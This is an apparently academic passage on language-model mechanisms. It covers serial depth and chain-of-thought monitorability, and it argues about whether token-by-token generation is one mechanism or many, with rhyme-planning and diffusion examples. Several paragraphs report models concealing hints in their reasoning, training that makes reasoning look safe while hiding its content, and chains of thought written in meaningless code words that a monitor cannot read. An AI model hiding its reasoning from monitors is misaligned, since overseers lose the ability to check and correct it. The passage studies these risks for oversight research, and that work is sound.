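Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a readable chain of thought and a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly increased serial computation by having models write more. Kimi K3 has an unusually high depth per layer, partly because some of its layers pass a state from token to token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, which the researchers attribute to a flaw in their measure. It counts every operation in a long run equally, no matter how little compute each one takes.

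OpenAI has given only a rough figure for the depth of its models' computation graphs. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the depth of its present frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They add that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth could be one reason, but the cause is unclear.

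A bound of this kind also depends on where the chain ends. In the 2026 LessWrong forum post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, Maarten Baert describes an exception to the limit of L cells. Looped models like Huginn can let an early loop at one token read vectors from a later loop at the previous token.

Suppose a model runs 10 loops per token but has room to store only 5, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. At the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 stored, so the chain of computation continues without first being turned into a word. Each further token can add about five loops to the chain, so ten tokens allow around 55 loops in sequence instead of 10. Even filler tokens would extend it. "Depth" could mean the depth for each token or for the whole text, and in such a model the two can differ greatly.

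Baert also tested how many steps of arithmetic OpenAI's models could do without writing anything down. At a 50 percent success rate, Astra could handle problems about four times as long as the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Baert then noticed that Astra could predict some answers without doing all the steps. On new versions of the problems designed to prevent such shortcuts, Astra still led by roughly a factor of three.

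This informal test doesn't show that Astra has an unusual architecture. One of the new versions consists only of swaps, which a network can combine in pairs, so a model that learned the pairing method could handle far longer lists with the same depth. A model could also do better by making more use of its layers. Success without written steps is therefore a poor measure of serial depth unless we know how the model solves the problem.

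### Whether the text describes the steps

A long chain has to pass through the text, but the derivation doesn't require the text to describe what the model is doing. A model tracking the five objects could replace each of the 120 rows with an arbitrary code word. The chain would be just as long and the answer just as good, but a reader couldn't understand the text. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the chain of thought is a string of zeros and ones that is meaningless without the circuit.

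A model might also reach its answer within one forward pass and then write a plausible derivation that plays no part in producing the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a chain of thought could at best serve as a log of a system's thoughts, and only if the system uses it to reason. We can test whether a model does so by changing a written step, such as E B A C D to E B A D C. If the model still gives the original answer, it probably reached that answer another way. If it continues from the changed row, it is using the text, though the words need not have their usual meaning for it.

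The tokens in a chain of thought can often be expected to carry their usual meaning, because language models learn from human writing, where that meaning is generally the most useful one for predicting what comes next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests with tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning. The models had difficulty hiding the relevant reasoning from a monitor while still succeeding. This is better evidence than plausible-looking text, but only for those models and tasks. Even a faithful intermediate step shows only the state the model has reached, not how the layers computed it from the previous one.

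Training can make a model's chain of thought less revealing, even when developers judge only the outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* studies this effect in models trained to produce outputs that look safe. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. Such reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both.

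Recent test results differ between current models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, another forum post, reports how often models follow a hint and then conceal it in their reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but concealed them at an average rate. GPT-5.5 concealed them most often and followed them moderately often. Whether a model needed to write out its reasoning to use a hint also depended on the model and the task.

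## Whether token-by-token generation is one mechanism or many runs

A model that writes a proof of 1,000 tokens runs its network about 1,000 times. We can describe this as a mechanism that runs 1,000 times, starting each time from the text so far and finishing with probabilities for the next token. We can also describe it as a single extended mechanism that starts from the prompt and finishes when the software picks the *end-of-text token*, a vocabulary entry that marks the end of the answer.

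| | Many runs | One extended mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The weights and the text so far | The weights and the prompt |
| Activities | The computations in the layers | Forward passes, choosing tokens and feeding them back |
| End | Probabilities for the next token | The end-of-text token |
| Earlier words of the answer | Part of the set-up | Products of earlier stages |

### Why this word, and why this proof

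Machamer and colleagues distinguish mechanisms partly by their start and finish conditions, so on their account generating one token and generating the whole sequence are two different mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule for choosing between them. The phenomenon we want to explain determines a mechanism's boundaries, and something is a component only if it is relevant to that phenomenon.

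Suppose a model proves that √2 is irrational. It begins "Suppose that √2 = a/b", derives a² = 2b², and writes "so a is even". To explain why the model wrote "even", we can look at one run and treat the preceding text as part of the set-up, although earlier runs produced that text.

We might also ask why the model wrote this proof and not one that counts prime factors. Perhaps the model gave "Suppose" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "Let" 0.4, the software drew "Suppose", and "Let" would have led to the other proof. Every later run already has "Suppose" in its input, so none of them explains the choice of method. The explanation has to include the first run and the software that drew the token.

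A defender of many runs could answer that all 1,000 runs together explain the proof. The probability of the whole answer is, after all, a product with one factor for each run:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here x is the prompt and the y's are the tokens of the answer. A list of runs explains the proof only if it also shows how the token drawn after one run becomes part of the input to the next. A list that includes those connections describes the extended mechanism.

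The extended mechanism is less regular than a single run. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the same prompt would lead to the same 1,000 tokens with a probability of about $10^{-46}$. Machamer and colleagues require a mechanism to work in mostly the same way under the same conditions, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia rules out mechanisms that usually fail to produce their phenomena. The extended mechanism can meet this requirement if the phenomenon is that the system produces a valid proof, but if the phenomenon is the exact wording, the mechanism is more like the one-off mechanisms that the minimal definitions allow.

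### The ribosome

Cells also make a long product by repeating a short cycle. A ribosome moves along a strand of messenger RNA and reads its bases in groups of three, called codons. At each codon, it adds one amino acid to the growing chain and then moves to the next. The cycle repeats until the ribosome reaches a *stop codon*, where another protein helps release the finished chain. A protein of 300 amino acids takes about 300 cycles.

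Biologists treat protein synthesis as one mechanism that includes the repeated cycle of adding amino acids. They can also study how the ribosome adds a single amino acid as a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues allow both, since in their view mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. They describe the ribosome as a "non-specific site" because the order of the amino acids comes from the RNA. The network's weights are similar in that they stay the same whatever the text is about.

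The runs of a language model also depend on each other more closely than the ribosome's cycles do. Each codon normally determines its own amino acid, so if the ribosome puts the wrong amino acid in fifth place, the rest of the sequence usually stays the same. But changing the fifth word of an answer can change every word after it, because the model has no finished template to read from. So if the ribosome's cycles belong to one mechanism, there is at least as much reason to think that the runs behind an answer do too.

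A ribosome stops at a codon that was in the RNA before it started, whereas a language model's end-of-text token is not in the text until the software picks it. The token's probability at each step depends on what the model has already written, so the system produces the length of the answer along with its content. A halting rule, by contrast, ends the computation for a single token. An engineer can confirm that the end-of-text token matters by setting its probability to zero, which makes the model go on writing past the point where it would have finished.

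Software may also stop a model at a length limit, possibly mid-sentence. The computation then ends before the mechanism has reached its normal termination condition. Something similar happens when a ribosome reaches the end of a damaged RNA that has lost its stop codon.

### Deleting the cache

The best argument for many runs is that the text is enough to carry the state of the process from one run to the next, provided that the weights stay the same. Suppose we stop a model when the text is 500 tokens long, delete the key-value cache and give the network the text again. It recomputes the stored vectors for all 500 positions and, up to rounding, gives the same probabilities for token 501. A chat service can do this, perhaps on a different machine, when a user returns to an old conversation. On this view, each run is a fresh use of the same mechanism on a slightly longer input.

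Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the output at position i in two ways. Leaving out the weights, these are

$$\hat{y}_i = G_i(x_1, \dots, x_i) = \tilde{G}_i(h_1, \dots, h_{i-1}, x_i).$$

The first function takes only the text as input, while the second takes the newest token and the hidden states h at all earlier positions. They give the same output because the network computed those hidden states from the text.

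This equality doesn't tell us which of the two describes an actual run. Suppose someone adds up 3, 5 and 4 as the numbers arrive. When the 4 arrives, they could add all three numbers again, or add 4 to a running total of 8. Erasing the 8 doesn't show whether they were using it, because they can work it out again. But if we secretly change the 8 to 10, someone who uses the running total gets 14, and someone who starts again gets 12.

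We can also run the deletion test the other way round. If we kept the cache and deleted the first 499 tokens, the network would still give the same probabilities for token 501. So the cache is also enough to carry the state, and the network no longer uses the old text.

The test also proves too much, because any deterministic mechanism passes this kind of test. With greedy decoding, we could delete both the cache and the answer so far, and the system would write the same answer again from the prompt. By the same reasoning, only the prompt would carry any state, and the words already generated would do nothing. Similarly, if we return a sodium channel to the same set-up conditions, its voltage gate will turn again, but the gate's turning still opens the pore.

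A defender of many runs can reply that text still has a special role. Rebuilding the cache from the text takes one forward pass, whereas regenerating the answer from the prompt takes all the passes again, in sequence. If the software sampled the tokens at random, the prompt doesn't determine them. This is a good reason to divide the process at the tokens, because the text then contains the result of each run. But the stages of one mechanism can also have clear boundaries, so this is not a reason to count each run as a separate mechanism.

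It would be hard to find the boundaries of the mechanism that produces an answer by looking for one thing that persists, because the same weights may serve thousands of conversations at once and one conversation can move between machines. Run 501 of the network belongs to the same mechanism as run 500 because its input includes the token chosen from run 500's output.

### Computing something for later

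Deleting the stored state doesn't settle whether it makes a difference in an actual run, or what it is for. Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the state at one position might help at later ones. In *pre-caching*, the network computes features because they are likely to be useful later, even though they are irrelevant to its next token. *Breadcrumbs* are features that help with the next token and also turn out to be useful later.

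The difference matters because a mechanism's components have to be relevant to the phenomenon. Unlike a breadcrumb, a pre-cached feature has no role in the run that computes it, so we can explain what it contributes only by considering a longer process.

Wu and colleagues used *myopic training* to separate the two. Normally, an error at token 20 adjusts the weights partly through the computations at earlier positions, so training can favor earlier computations that help predict token 20. Myopic training blocks this route. Later positions can still use earlier states, but the network isn't trained to make those states useful to later positions.

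In an artificial task, the network received a random number $x_n$ at each position and usually only had to return it. With probability p, it had to return this sum over the ten previous numbers instead:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

The easiest way for a two-layer network to do this is to compute one sine at each position and add up the stored sines when the sum is needed. With p = 0.01, the loss was 0.096 after ordinary training and 1.10 after myopic training, while always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26. Each sine had about a 90 percent chance of never being needed ($0.99^{10}$ is about 0.90), but ordinary training still taught the network to compute it.

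Pre-caching mattered much less in ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a network that could not use earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of using earlier positions. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important with size.

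Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Myopic training hardly harmed grammatical features, but pre-caching helped the models learn how far into a story they were. Losses on different texts are not directly comparable, and the methods also differ. Wu and colleagues let later errors adjust the weights that turn earlier states into keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues describe a method that blocks this too, which may account for some of the larger difference.

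Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, which they call *circuit sharing*. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it has no use. A feature that doesn't help with the next token therefore may not be preparation for later ones.

They also tested Google's Gemma 2 2B by removing features one at a time. Features that mainly affected later predictions were less useful than others for linearly predicting tokens up to five places ahead. They consider this strong evidence that the ability to predict ahead comes from breadcrumbs. But a result averaged over ordinary text could easily miss the few places where preparation matters most, such as the end of a line in a rhyming poem. How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on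 text from a formal grammar mainly computed information about the next few tokens before they started writing. When the task was to find a path through a graph, models computed more about tokens further ahead.

Pre-cached features and breadcrumbs differ in why training produced them. This difference doesn't affect the deletion test, because later runs can use a stored feature of either kind.

### Planned rhymes

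Experiments on poetry come closer to changing the running total. In the couplet about the carrot, Lindsey and colleagues found that the planned word also affected the words before it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

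Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the ends of lines that rhymed with one sound, did the same for another sound, and took the difference. They then added a multiple of this difference to the residual stream at one position near the end of a poem's first line.

Given a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma2 9B normally continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "pain", it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring". The first line still ended in "brick", so altering the stored state at one position had changed the later words without changing the text before them. If we deleted the altered cache and recomputed it without steering, the model would presumably rhyme with "brick"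 again.

The researchers also traced part of the route in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which read from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. In four couplets, giving only these two heads their steered values reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect. This is good evidence that stored state causally affects what the model writes in an actual run, even though that state could be recomputed from the text alone.

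The evidence that this state is a plan is weaker. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers, but it might only change the sound the model has to rhyme with, without making it choose a rhyme in advance. Steering at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its planned words, had a marked effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When steered, Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", and the words before "light" make it a likely ending even without the first line. By this point, the text contains some of the preparation that was previously only in the stored vectors.

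Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a specific word or concept, and that representation must cause the model both to write the word or concept later and to write suitable words before it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made it more likely in models that had wrongly preferred "a". The same features had almost no effect when "a" was correct, probably because models choose "a" by default.

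In rhyming couplets, however, even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead. Maar and colleagues report planning in Qwen-3 models too, so the two teams partly disagree about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count a shift towards a family of rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen look for a particular word. Models may also differ, since *Where's the Plan?* (2026) concludes that whether planning information is localized at a particular site depends on a model's size and architecture.

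Explaining planning doesn't always require more than one run. A model's choice of "an" depends on a word it hasn't written yet, but the features for that word are active in the same run that chooses the article, so we can explain the choice with one run. To explain how the model writes a whole line that ends in a rhyme, we need the state at the end of the previous line and the runs that used it, which makes those runs stages of one process.

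### Text that changes after it is written

Text diffusion models are a harder case because they don't write from left to right. A common design starts with a row of blanks. In each pass, the network gives probabilities for all the positions at once, and the software fills in some of them. Some, like DiffusionGemma, can also revise earlier words. A short example might go like this:

| Pass | Draft |
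|---|---|
| 1 | The dog ___ ___ loudly |
| 2 | The dog were barking loudly |
| 3 | The dogs were barking loudly |

The many-runs description has to change for a diffusion model, because each run turns one draft into the next instead of adding a token. One run can explain why "dog" became "dogs", but we need several to explain why the finished sentence contains "dogs", because the model first wrote "dog" and then wrote a verb that didn't fit it. In token-by-token generation, a word is final once the software has picked it, so an explanation of one word can stop at one run.

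The absence of any hidden state between two runs is a poor reason to count them as separate mechanisms, as diffusion language models show. Positions in the draft can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so changing one word may change the vectors at every other position. The simplest software therefore recomputes all the vectors from the new draft on each pass, which leaves no cache for the deletion test to delete. Although only text carries over from one pass to the next, the passes work together at least as closely as the runs of an ordinary model, since each pass can correct the one before.

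In a diffusion model, an end-of-text token marks where the text ends but doesn't stop generation, since the token might appear at position 40 in one draft and disappear from the next. The process ends after a fixed number of passes, or when the draft has settled enough to satisfy a halting rule. The last word of a sentence can also appear before the second. We can still treat the whole process as one mechanism whose stages are successive drafts, though these stages don't follow the order of the words.
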